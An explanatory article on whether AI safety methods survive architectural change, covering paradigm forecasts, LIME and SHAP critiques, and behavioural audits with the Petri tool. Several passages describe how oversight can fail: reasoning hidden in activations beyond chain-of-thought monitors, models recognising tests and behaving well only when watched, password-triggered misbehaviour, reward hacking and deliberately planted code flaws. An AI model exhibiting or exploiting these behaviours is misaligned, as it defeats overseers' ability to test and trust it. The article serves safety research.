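# Designing safety research to stay valid for unforeseen AI architectures

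## What does it mean for safety research to survive a change of architecture?

AI safety researchers look for ways to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals their developers never intended. Work on the second danger is called alignment. Most safety experiments today use large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants. Nobody knows whether the most dangerous future systems will also be large language models, so some researchers choose methods that do not depend on how an AI works inside.

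A system's *architecture* is its design: how its parts compute, what it remembers, and what form its learned parameters take. A method or result is *architecture-independent* when none of its stated assumptions are about that design. It *transfers* when it works on a different kind of system from the one researchers developed it on. A method may fail on a new system even if it states no assumptions about design, and methods that make many such assumptions sometimes transfer.

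### How today's systems work

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sums, such as replacing every negative value with zero. The stored numbers are the network's parameters, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. The intermediate results, called activations, change with each input, while the parameters normally stay the same.

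Training sets the network's parameters, rather than a programmer choosing them. It starts from random values, runs the network on examples and measures its error with a formula called the loss. It then calculates how much a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. This list of slopes is the gradient. For parameters θ, loss L and a small step size η, each training step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), which moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Repeating this step many times is called gradient descent.

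The transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, underlies today's large language models. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a mechanism called attention computes a weight for every earlier token and mixes in information from those tokens according to the weights. Older recurrent networks had to read a training text one token at a time, but a transformer can process all the tokens at once, which made training on huge amounts of text practical.

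In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards some attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can take only so many steps in sequence before it must output something. The written steps go back in as input, which lets the model continue the calculation, and they also happen to be readable by people.

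Safety researchers can study such a model with black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs, or with white-box methods, which use its parameters, activations or gradients.

### How a future system could differ

Alignment researcher Tim Hua asked whether work on language models would still help if the first AI capable of seizing power were something else. Hua defined a language-model AI by its training process, in which developers pretrain it on large amounts of data and then refine it with further training, using gradient descent throughout. Most of the departures described here come from Hua's list, which starts with systems close to present ones and moves to less similar ones.

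The nearest change of architecture is a language model that keeps learning in use. It would gain most of its abilities by updating a store of memories as it worked, without changing its parameters. A month after release, it might behave quite differently from the system that was tested. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses a more drastic case, in which a model could rebuild its own concepts while running. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work.) Such a model might change its goals after training had ended, and so undo whatever training had achieved. The paper leaves this risk for later work, partly because transformers give up the capacity for long sequential reasoning in return for parallel training. Reasoning powerful enough to cause the problem may therefore need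 "significant architectural innovation", so a new architecture could bring the risk back.

A system could also reason by feeding its own activations forward as long lists of numbers, instead of writing words and reading them back, and an overseer would then have no text to inspect. In a neurosymbolic hybrid, a neural network works with explicit symbolic machinery, such as a logic engine. Much of the system's ability comes from the symbolic part, so studying only the network would miss it.

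The order of learning might change too. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* considers it lucky that language models learn language and an understanding of human values in pretraining, before they become strong agents, so developers can talk to them while still shaping them. If a system instead learned to pursue goals first, perhaps through reinforcement learning in simulated worlds, and gained broad knowledge only later, developers could not talk to it before it became a strong agent.

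Hua also includes systems of many agents that are far more powerful together than any member alone, as a human society is. For such systems, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points to a weakness in its own defences against misuse, which rely on dangerous abilities appearing in advanced models from a few central developers who can put safeguards on them. If the danger came from the interaction of many parts, each easy to copy, a criminal could rebuild the safeguarded part without its safeguards.

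The most distant case is systems that other AIs design. In Hua's example, an AI teaches its successor law by directly adjusting the successor's parameters and modules, instead of training it on law textbooks as a developer would today.

These changes can happen gradually. Developers can add a new type of layer to a transformer, find that it helps, and phase out the old layers over several generations. At some point, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether the model is still a transformer.

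### A ladder of assumptions

How much any of these changes would hurt a safety method depends on what the method assumes. The common assumptions can be roughly ordered from those that nearly any AI would satisfy to those that only some current models do.

| Assumption | A method that relies on it | A change that would remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system is a program running on a computer | Control: limiting the program's permissions, watching its actions, keeping the power to halt it | None of the departures above |
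| It learned its abilities from data | Amplified oversight: using AI assistance to judge whether an action is good, then training on the judgements | An AI that writes its successor's parameters directly |
| It learned by gradient descent | Adding a term to the loss that penalises an unwanted internal pattern | Learning through an updated memory store |
| It is a transformer | Tracing which earlier tokens the attention mechanism draws on | A return to recurrent networks |
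| It reasons in readable text | Chain-of-thought monitoring: a person or a second model reads the reasoning for signs of bad intent | Reasoning that stays in activations |

A change of architecture threatens a safety method only if it breaks an assumption the method depends on. A method can depend on one assumption without depending on every more basic one. For example, a chain-of-thought monitor needs honest, readable reasoning, but it works the same way whether a transformer or a recurrent network wrote the text. Control as a general idea needs only the most basic assumption, but a particular control scheme that uses a chain-of-thought monitor as its alarm also needs honest, readable reasoning.

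The table lists only the assumptions that people tend to notice. Testing a model's behaviour before release also assumes that the program will stay the same afterwards, even though the method looks as if it should work on any program. A system with a growing memory violates that assumption, yet it is still a program, a product of learning and quite possibly a transformer.

The rungs also help clarify the word "paradigm", which writers use at very different scales. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that the current paradigm will continue, and defines it as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into abilities, and finding algorithms that do this more efficiently. This definition covers both language models and the game-playing systems that combined deep networks with search. It excludes uploaded human minds and systems that make minimal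 use of learning. Replacing the transformer would therefore not necessarily change the paradigm, even though researchers who study attention would need a new subject.

### The case that a new paradigm could void present work

In the 1890s New York relied on more than 100,000 horses to move people and freight, and their manure was becoming a danger to public health. Planners could restrict the horses, which would have stalled the city's growth, or look for better ways to clean up after them. The automobile then removed the manure problem but brought exhaust fumes and drunk drivers, which work on manure had not prepared anyone to handle.

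This story entered the debate about AI safety in 2018 as a warning that researchers may be working on a problem that will vanish, as the manure did, or on a solution that will go out of date while the problem remains. Cars injure pedestrians, as runaway horses did, but airbags and traffic lights don't resemble anything used to restrain a horse. The argument included a list of foundations of machine learning that might not last, such as the split between training a system and deploying it, learning by gradient steps, and agents whose designers specify the effects of every action beforehand. Most of the list was expected to be obsolete within decades. Eight years later, developers of the leading models still rely on gradient descent and still largely separate training from release, but agents with a fixed set of actions have given way to models that write code and operate software tools.

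*Look For Principles Which Will Carry Over To The Next Paradigm*, an essay from early 2022, predicted faster turnover, with the next paradigm less than five years away. Its evidence was the preceding decade, in which attention moved from image classifiers to image generators and then to transformers and language models. Its cautionary example is the team of Chris Olah, who pioneered the study of what individual parts of image networks compute. The essay claims that the team had to start again from almost nothing when the field moved to transformers. This is probably too harsh, because the idea of a circuit, a small group of connected parts that performs an identifiable job, carried over to transformers, and the team's quick progress on the new models suggests that its skills did too.

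The essay proposes looking for principles simple and general enough to outlast their first formulation. Its main example is a theorem published in 1918 by the mathematician Emmy Noether, which showed that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. For instance, energy is conserved because the laws are the same at all times. Noether's proof covered only the equations of classical physics. It did not carry over when quantum mechanics replaced those equations, but the link between symmetry and conservation did. Applying this approach to neural networks would mean, at a minimum, preferring tools that work on both image and text models.

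The five-year period in the essay's prediction ends in early 2027, and large language models still lead the field. Whether that counts against the prediction depends on how broadly one defines a paradigm. The essay treats the move from image generators to transformers as a change of paradigm, whereas Google DeepMind's definition puts all of deep learning in the same one. The two sources disagree less about how fast AI changes than about how much of a safety method would stop working after a change of that size, which varies by method.

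A larger-scale change would disrupt safety research, even according to people who do not expect one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives several reasons to think the present paradigm will hold. Developers have increased the computation in their largest training runs about fourfold a year, on hardware that suits current methods. Many people have the skills these methods require, and no mature competitor is in view. The paper acknowledges that rising costs could push investors towards cheaper alternatives, and that there have been many paradigm shifts in the past. According to the paper, a stall in progress within the paradigm would make much of its safety plan irrelevant but would also remove much of the danger, whereas a new paradigm would leave the danger in place and require the plan to be fundamentally reconsidered.

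### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who directs the Alignment Research Center, had already answered much of this argument in November 2016, when he wrote about "prosaic AGI", a system that can replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He thought there was a more than 10 percent chance that developers would build AGI this way, and that it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. Nobody had a workable way to make reinforcement learning carry out human wishes rather than maximise an easily calculated score, and he saw no reason to expect the remaining engineering to supply one.

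Christiano argued in part that the alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on details such as the architecture or the training algorithm. He also put a limit on how much knowing those details could help. Suppose each possible architecture needed a completely different approach, and let *p* be the probability of the likeliest one. A researcher who works only on that architecture does useful work with probability *p*. Knowing the true architecture in advance would raise that probability to 1, which makes the work at most 1/*p* times as valuable. If *p* is one quarter, an hour of work after the architecture is known is worth at most four hours now. But waiting means giving up work that would help if powerful AI arrives soon. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times more if powerful AI arrives within fifteen years than if it arrives later, and an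 early arrival also makes familiar techniques more likely.

The calculation is sound, but it needs a list of possible architectures with a probability for each, and the city planner's list did not include the automobile. For designs nobody has imagined, Christiano argued instead that whatever AGI people eventually build will probably use many of the same techniques as prosaic AGI and present the same difficulties. That is a judgement about technology, and the 1/*p* argument provides no evidence for it.

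In 2026 Christiano reread the essay and judged that it described the present well. It had imagined a large neural network that reproduces fast human thinking, combined with simple mechanisms for memory and attention, with the whole system trained by some form of reinforcement learning. He suspects that the changes before broadly superhuman AI will be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years.

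This is an impressive forecast, even allowing for Christiano having assessed it himself, but it covers only broad features of AI systems. The essay got learning, large networks and reinforcement learning right, but he wrote it before the transformer existed, and models began reasoning at length in readable text later still. A researcher who believed all of it in 2016 and then spent years dissecting the recurrent language models of the day would have seen much of that work become outdated within a few years. Christiano's argument gives good grounds for working on problems common to learning systems in general, but much weaker support for methods that need attention heads or an honest chain of thought.

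He also doesn't think that present methods will keep working just because the architecture stays the same. He estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control techniques will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he attributes this risk to growing capability. Even if models are still transformers that reason in English, training may teach a sufficiently capable one to behave well only where misbehaviour would be penalised, and human overseers may eventually be unable to recognise a harmful action even when another AI points it out.

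## How well have LIME and SHAP, built to explain any model, held up?

Christiano's forecast concerned which problems would last. LIME and SHAP, two tools for explaining AI decisions, allow a more direct test, because researchers built them to work on any model and the field has since changed its models. Both appeared shortly before the transformer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME and argued that ignoring a model's internals "provides flexibility to explain future classifiers". (A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories.)

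LIME and SHAP come from explainable AI, a field that mostly deals with decisions such as loan approvals and diagnoses, not with misaligned systems. Their explanations are model-agnostic, meaning they account for a model's output only by querying the model on altered inputs. Both tools have been heavily used and criticized for a decade, which makes them the longest-running test of an architecture-independent method.

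### How LIME works

LIME breaks an input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with random pieces removed, and records the model's output f(z) for each copy z. Copies closer to the original get more weight. The weight of a copy at distance D is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows.

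LIME then fits a simple model to these results. For each piece i, let z′ᵢ be 1 if the piece is present and 0 if it is missing. The simple model is g(z′) = w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + …, and LIME chooses the numbers w to minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

while keeping all but a handful of them at zero. The remaining numbers are the explanation. A large positive w for a word means that, for texts close to this one, removing the word tends to lower the output.

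LIME doesn't depend on what happens inside f, but it does make assumptions about how f behaves. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out two cases where these assumptions fail. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and missing patches can express the reason. And if the model's output is highly nonlinear even among close copies of the input, no weighted sum will describe it well.

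Within those limits, LIME could reveal flaws that test accuracy did not. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 percent accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

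### How SHAP works

SHAP uses the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. In Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the players are the separate parts of the input, called features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output.

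Let v(S) be the output one would expect if one knew only the features in the set S. With M features in all, the credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words: reveal the features one at a time, note how much the expected output moves when i appears, and average that movement over all possible orders.

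Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula gives each feature a single additive credit while meeting three conditions. The credits must add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output. A feature absent from the input must get zero credit. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's credit must not fall.

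The exact sum needs v for every set of features, and 30 features form more than a billion sets, so in practice SHAP estimates the sum from a sample. One approach averages over a random selection of orders. Another, Kernel SHAP, reuses LIME's regression. Lundberg and Lee showed that it returns Shapley values if a copy with s of its M pieces present gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s pieces from M. These weights are highest for copies with almost everything or almost nothing present, whereas LIME gives the most weight to copies with little missing.

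### One model, two explanations

Most models cannot run with a feature left blank, so someone has to decide what "knowing only some of the features" means. Suppose a model takes two inputs and returns x₁. In the data, x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ always equals x₁. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 of credit to divide between the two features.

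The independent version of SHAP fills in an unknown feature with values drawn from the data at random, ignoring the known features. The conditional version draws only values that fit with what is known. They differ in one row:

| Known features | Expected output, independent version | Expected output, conditional version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
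| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the independent version, revealing x₁ adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and revealing x₂ never adds anything, so x₁ gets a credit of 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25. Both versions satisfy all three conditions. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version and offer independence as a simplification. Kernel SHAP normally uses this simplification (R-bloggers, *Permutation SHAP versus Kernel SHAP*, 2023).

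Nothing in the model settles which answer is right. The independent version shows which inputs the model uses, while the conditional version shows which inputs help predict its output. If a lender's model receives both postcode and ethnicity but uses only postcode, which closely tracks ethnicity, an auditor would find no credit for ethnicity with the independent version and a good deal with the conditional one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that the game-theory setup does not match the uses people propose for it, and advises against it outside narrow settings where the numbers have a clear meaning.

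Duplicated features cause trouble for other ranking methods too. A second program that returns x₂ would behave identically on every input that ever occurs, and training might produce either program. A ranking that reflects what each program computes must flip between them. A ranking that stays fixed is wrong about one of them, and a tie leaves the features unordered. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly related, and its proof was checked in the Lean proof language. The theorem applies to any type of model, but the size of the imbalance between related features depends on the type. It is unlimited for the lasso, a linear method that tends to keep one of two similar features and drop the other. In a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it shrinks as the number of trees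 grows.

### Running and informing

A method *still runs* on a new system if people can carry out its steps and get an output. It *still informs* if that output helps someone answer a question about the system more accurately than they could without it. Ignoring a model's internals ensures that a method still runs, but not that it still informs.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether SHAP credits reveal how a model behaves. One question is whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output, which is what a rejected loan applicant wants to know. The paper proves that, in the worst case, anyone who answers from SHAP credits alone can do no better than guessing. Formally, specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, a limit that a coin toss also reaches. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present, and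 specificity is the chance of correctly reporting its absence.

The reason is easiest to see in a model with one feature. Because the credits must add up to the gap between the output and the average output, the feature's credit is f(x) minus that average. The average depends on what the model does everywhere else in the data. So if one model rises at x and another falls at x, both can be reshaped far from x until their credits match. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to allow this reshaping, and ordinary neural networks qualify. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results, an inference that does not hold in general.

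A worst-case theorem leaves open whether the methods work better on trained networks, so the team also ran experiments. On each of eight standard datasets, they trained ten networks, picked 20 test examples and compared the explanations with the effect of changing a feature. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tables of data. On images, every method they tried did about as well as guessing.

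Querying the model directly worked better. To test whether a model responds to a watermark covering ten pixels, one can change those pixels many times and watch the output. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 queries will detect more than 90 percent of the models that respond and never flag one that does not. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. This test also treats the model as a black box, so lack of access to internals does not explain SHAP's failure. SHAP reduces the model's behaviour to one number per feature before anyone has specified a question. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that crediting single features fails even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, but that crediting groups of features can succeed.

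### Credit for features that do not matter

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) require only that a feature that plays no part in a decision get no credit. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of features that, once fixed, guarantees the output.

One of their examples has three yes-or-no inputs. If x₁ is 1, the model returns x₂; otherwise it returns x₃. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0, and fixing x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantees that output for any value of x₃. Yet x₃ gets a Shapley value of 1/8. For the input (1, 1, 1), x₁ is relevant but gets a Shapley value of exactly zero.

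Huang and Marques-Silva then checked all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features. For 99.67 percent of the functions, exact Shapley values give credit to an irrelevant feature on at least one of the 16 possible inputs. For about 62 percent, they rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one on at least one input. Across all 1,048,576 combinations of function and input, this misranking occurs in about one in ten. For classifiers trained on six small datasets, exact Shapley values misranked features on between 3 and 59 percent of inputs. The SHAP software, which approximates these values, reproduced their order of features on only 3.53 percent of 3,200 inputs.

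A defender can reply that x₃ does affect the program whenever x₁ is 0, and that Shapley values average over such cases by design. This fairly answers the charge of miscalculation, but it will not help a doctor who reads the features at the top of the list as the reasons for this patient's diagnosis. The critics have since proposed fixes. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue in *The Explanation Game* for keeping Shapley values under a new definition, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* proposes changes to existing software that barely affect its speed. In July 2026 Marques-Silva was still presenting a corrected version, nuSHAP, at conferences.

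### When explanations disagree

People who use these tools rarely know why a model actually produced an output, so they often run several methods and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

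The team then compared six methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP and four that use the model's gradients) on tables, news text and photographs. For the news text, which a recurrent network classified, the team compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of those words held the same position in both lists. But on photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked image segments in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. The methods tended to disagree more when there were more features, and on tables they disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a simple linear model. These results suggest that disagreement could be worse for larger systems with longer inputs.

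Some disagreement is expected, since LIME's numbers are slopes and SHAP's are shares of a total. Chance could also contribute, because LIME draws its altered copies at random, so a second run on the same input can give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that weighting the copies by closeness made the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reports sources of uncertainty in the procedure "that should not be overlooked". Using more samples reduces the noise but requires more queries. Krishna and colleagues used enough samples (3,000 altered copies per prediction for LIME on tables) that adding more hardly changed the explanations, so sampling noise accounts for little of the disagreement they measured.

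Other researchers have shown that a model's builder can also make such explanations misleading on purpose.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, and treating explanations as one signal among several. However, even when two methods agree about a model, both can be wrong.

### Do the explanations help people?

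The original LIME experiments were encouraging. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Answering the same questions twice may have made some students more suspicious, but the change is large. In another test, people with no training in machine learning used explanations to mark misleading words for deletion, and text classifiers retrained without those words did better on new web pages.

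In both cases, a list of patches or words could show the flaw, and people could recognise a bad reason. Later research is less favourable. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists misunderstood their interpretability tools and could not use them effectively to debug models. They also cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at noticing a model's mistakes.

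Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When people saw a disagreement between Kernel SHAP and another method, they chose Kernel SHAP two thirds of the time. A third of the reasons people gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and about another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition defeats the purpose of an explanation if the model is using a cue nobody expected. Of the 14 participants who met such conflicts in their own work, only two had a way to measure which explanation was more accurate.

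### What survived

LIME and SHAP have held up well in the sense that they still run on new architectures. *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models* describes a trial on a new kind of network that comes already trained and reads a whole table of examples before making a prediction. The trial used permutation importance, a model-agnostic relative of SHAP that shuffles one column at a time and measures how much accuracy drops. The standard code worked without changes, but it took 104 seconds on a laptop for a table of 1,000 rows, far longer than a random forest would need. These networks need little or no training on a new table but are slow to predict, which slows any method that queries the model for many predictions. The architecture therefore affects how long each query takes, though it may not affect how many are needed.

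LIME and SHAP also remain in common use, especially on tabular data. *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), published on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, lists both among the usual methods. But SHAP's popularity is weaker evidence for architecture-independent tools than it appears. R-bloggers calls SHAP the predominant way to interpret black-box models, especially tree-based ones, for which the TreeSHAP algorithm is very fast. TreeSHAP is fast because it exploits the branching structure of decision trees, so it works only on tree-based models. For other models, users need slower general algorithms or shortcuts specific to another design, such as Deep SHAP for neural networks. Many people who adopted SHAP were therefore using a method tied to one architecture.

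*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends continued use and warns against "explainability nihilism". It finds that different methods often give similar explanations in practice, even where theory predicts problems. That fits the better results on small tables, where models can be simple and there are few features to rank. But *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) views the same pattern less favorably. It argues that the guarantees hold in simple cases where people hardly need an explanation, and mean little for deep networks with very many inputs.

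### Language models

A prompt of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets, and every query to a large model takes time and money. Deleting words also produces broken sentences unlike anything the model normally receives. Because the output is text, someone must first choose a number to explain, such as the probability of a particular answer.

Researchers have adapted by using SHAP in smaller roles. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) notes that the computation required limits the use of Shapley methods on large language models. It studies the grading of classroom transcripts, comparing the sentences that large models named as their reasons with SHAP rankings computed on other pretrained language models. It tests both by deleting the top-ranked sentences and measuring how much the score changes. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) uses CC-SHAP, which computes how much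 each part of the input contributed to a model's answer and to its written explanation of that answer, then compares the two sets of contributions. A mismatch is a reason to doubt the explanation, which could still be false even if the two match.

Neither use settles whether an explanation is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open problem, because researchers cannot observe the reasoning directly and indirect measures can lead to different conclusions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of medical reasoning in commercial models, says that SHAP and LIME expose only "shallow feature associations" and tests the models' behaviour instead.

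For alignment, the shallowness of these explanations matters more than the computation they require. Suppose a language model writes a program with a security hole. With enough queries, SHAP could show which words of the request made the faulty line more likely, but the same words might rank highest whether the model made a mistake or planted the hole deliberately. A better test would be to change the circumstances, for example by telling the model that an expert will review the code, and see whether the hole disappears. This also requires only queries.

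## How much can be learned from a system's behaviour alone?

Much safety testing works by changing a model's circumstances and observing what it does. These tests need only inputs and outputs, so they are the obvious choice for anyone who expects future systems to be built differently. They also avoid the main weakness of LIME and SHAP, because the tester starts with a question about the system and designs the inputs to answer it.

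A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, such as breaking into a simulated company network. An alignment evaluation measures what a system tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it lies to a user to get a task finished. In both, observing the behaviour is stronger evidence than not observing it. A system that breaks into the simulated network has shown that it can, whatever its architecture, but one that fails may lack the skill, may have needed better instructions or tools, or may have held back on purpose.

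OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the company's methods into fixed sets of tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which someone actively looks for bad behaviour. Fixed tests are easy to repeat on each new model, but they cover only the risks that someone anticipated. Auditing can go beyond those risks, but until recently it took a lot of human labour.

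### An audit from start to finish

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates much of that labour. One language model, the auditor, simulates the people and computer systems that the model under test, the target, interacts with in an invented situation. A third model, the judge, then scores the record of the interaction.

An audit begins with a seed, a short instruction on what the auditor should look for. In one seed from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor plays a user with irrational or destructive plans to see whether the target will support them. The auditor plans a scenario and writes the target's system message, the standing instructions that a developer would normally supply. It can also give the target invented tools, such as an email account or a file search. When the target uses one, the auditor makes up the result instead of running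 real code.

The auditor then sends a first message as the user, and the target replies. If the target calls a tool, the auditor supplies a plausible output. If the target refuses or gives a lukewarm answer, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. When the conversation ends, the judge scores the transcript against a fixed list of concerns, such as deception, and researchers can read the worst cases themselves.

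In its first trial, Petri ran 111 seeds on 14 leading models and drew out lying, cooperation with harmful requests and attempts to undermine oversight. The current version includes more than 170 seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Anthropic has used the tool on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool would be independent of any AI developer.

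Petri can test any large language model without access to its parameters, but the target must be able to hold a conversation, follow a system message and call tools. Rolling back a conversation also works only if deleting the last few messages returns the target to its earlier state. This holds for a model whose only memory of the conversation is the text, but a system that updates a memory store as it works would retain information from the deleted attempt unless the testers could also restore the store. Adapting Petri to targets that don't meet these requirements is much easier than developing a new method of reading a network's internals, and version 3.0 separates the auditor from the target so that users can replace either one.

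### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, and testers try n inputs chosen independently at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln(0.05) is very nearly 3. After n clean trials, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would occur less than 5 percent of the time.

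To show that a system fails less than once in a million trials, testers need about three million trials with no failures. Even at one failure in a million, a product that handles 100 million requests a day would fail 100 times a day. Three million trials may be impractical if each one is an hour of autonomous work instead of a single answer. Some researchers therefore try to estimate the rates of rare failures from a network's computation, without sampling.

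The bound also holds only when real inputs are distributed like the test inputs. Let t(x) be how often an input x appears in testing and u(x) how often it appears in real use. If u(x) is never more than k times t(x), the real failure rate is at most k times the rate in testing, so the bound becomes 3k/n. If requests involving payroll records make up one in 1,000 test inputs but one in ten real ones, k is at least 100, and the bound after three million trials without a failure is no lower than one failure in 10,000. Testing gives no bound for kinds of input that never appear in it, so a model that misbehaves only after seeing a particular password could pass any number of random tests.

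This calculation does not apply to Petri's results, because the auditor picks its inputs deliberately and retries when the target behaves well. A bad transcript proves that the target can behave that way, but the share of bad transcripts is not an estimate of how often the target does so in ordinary use.

Small changes in a question can also affect whether a system answers correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try, and for every family they succeeded at least once in four tries. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8 percent.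 Among the weaker models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently reached 80 percentage points.

Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time will get four independent answers all right only 89 percent of the time. The exam also measures simple mistakes, which are different from misaligned goals, and its questions are based on ones that at least one model had already got wrong. Still, the result illustrates why a score that is good enough for a capability test can be poor for a safety test. Succeeding once in four tries is enough to prove a capability, but not to show safety when the task is to refuse to help build a weapon, because a single failure may be a disaster.

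### Models that recognise a test

The 3/n calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in testing and in use. A capable model may detect that it is being tested, for example from an implausible company name or a suspiciously convenient chance to cheat, and act differently. Researchers call such detection "evaluation awareness". If it leads a model to behave well only in tests, more trials of the same sort will not reveal how it behaves in use.

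Most attempts to deal with the problem make tests more realistic. Anthropic's second version of Petri added a classifier that keeps the auditor's messages realistic. The developers also used cases where the target's reasoning mentioned a test to improve the scenarios. Anthropic expected this to reduce cases where the target recognised a test without saying so, but had no concrete evidence of how much. Removing the details that make models remark on a test could leave others that they notice but don't mention.

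In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) supplied the auditor with system messages, tool definitions and code from real use. They scored the audits by how hard they were to distinguish from genuine interactions. In audits for reward hacking (satisfying a scoring procedure without doing the intended task), the average score rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, but the rate of hacking did not change significantly. Perhaps recognising the test had little influence on this behaviour, or even the improved audits were too easy to recognise.

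Auditors can go further by using a real setting instead of an invented one. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside a real coding agent, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions when it works on a programmer's files. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that this software supplies the system message and tools, so the auditor no longer writes them. When researchers combined Dish with a step that repeatedly criticises and revises the auditor's messages, the realism score tripled, and remarks about being tested appeared much less often in the targets' output.

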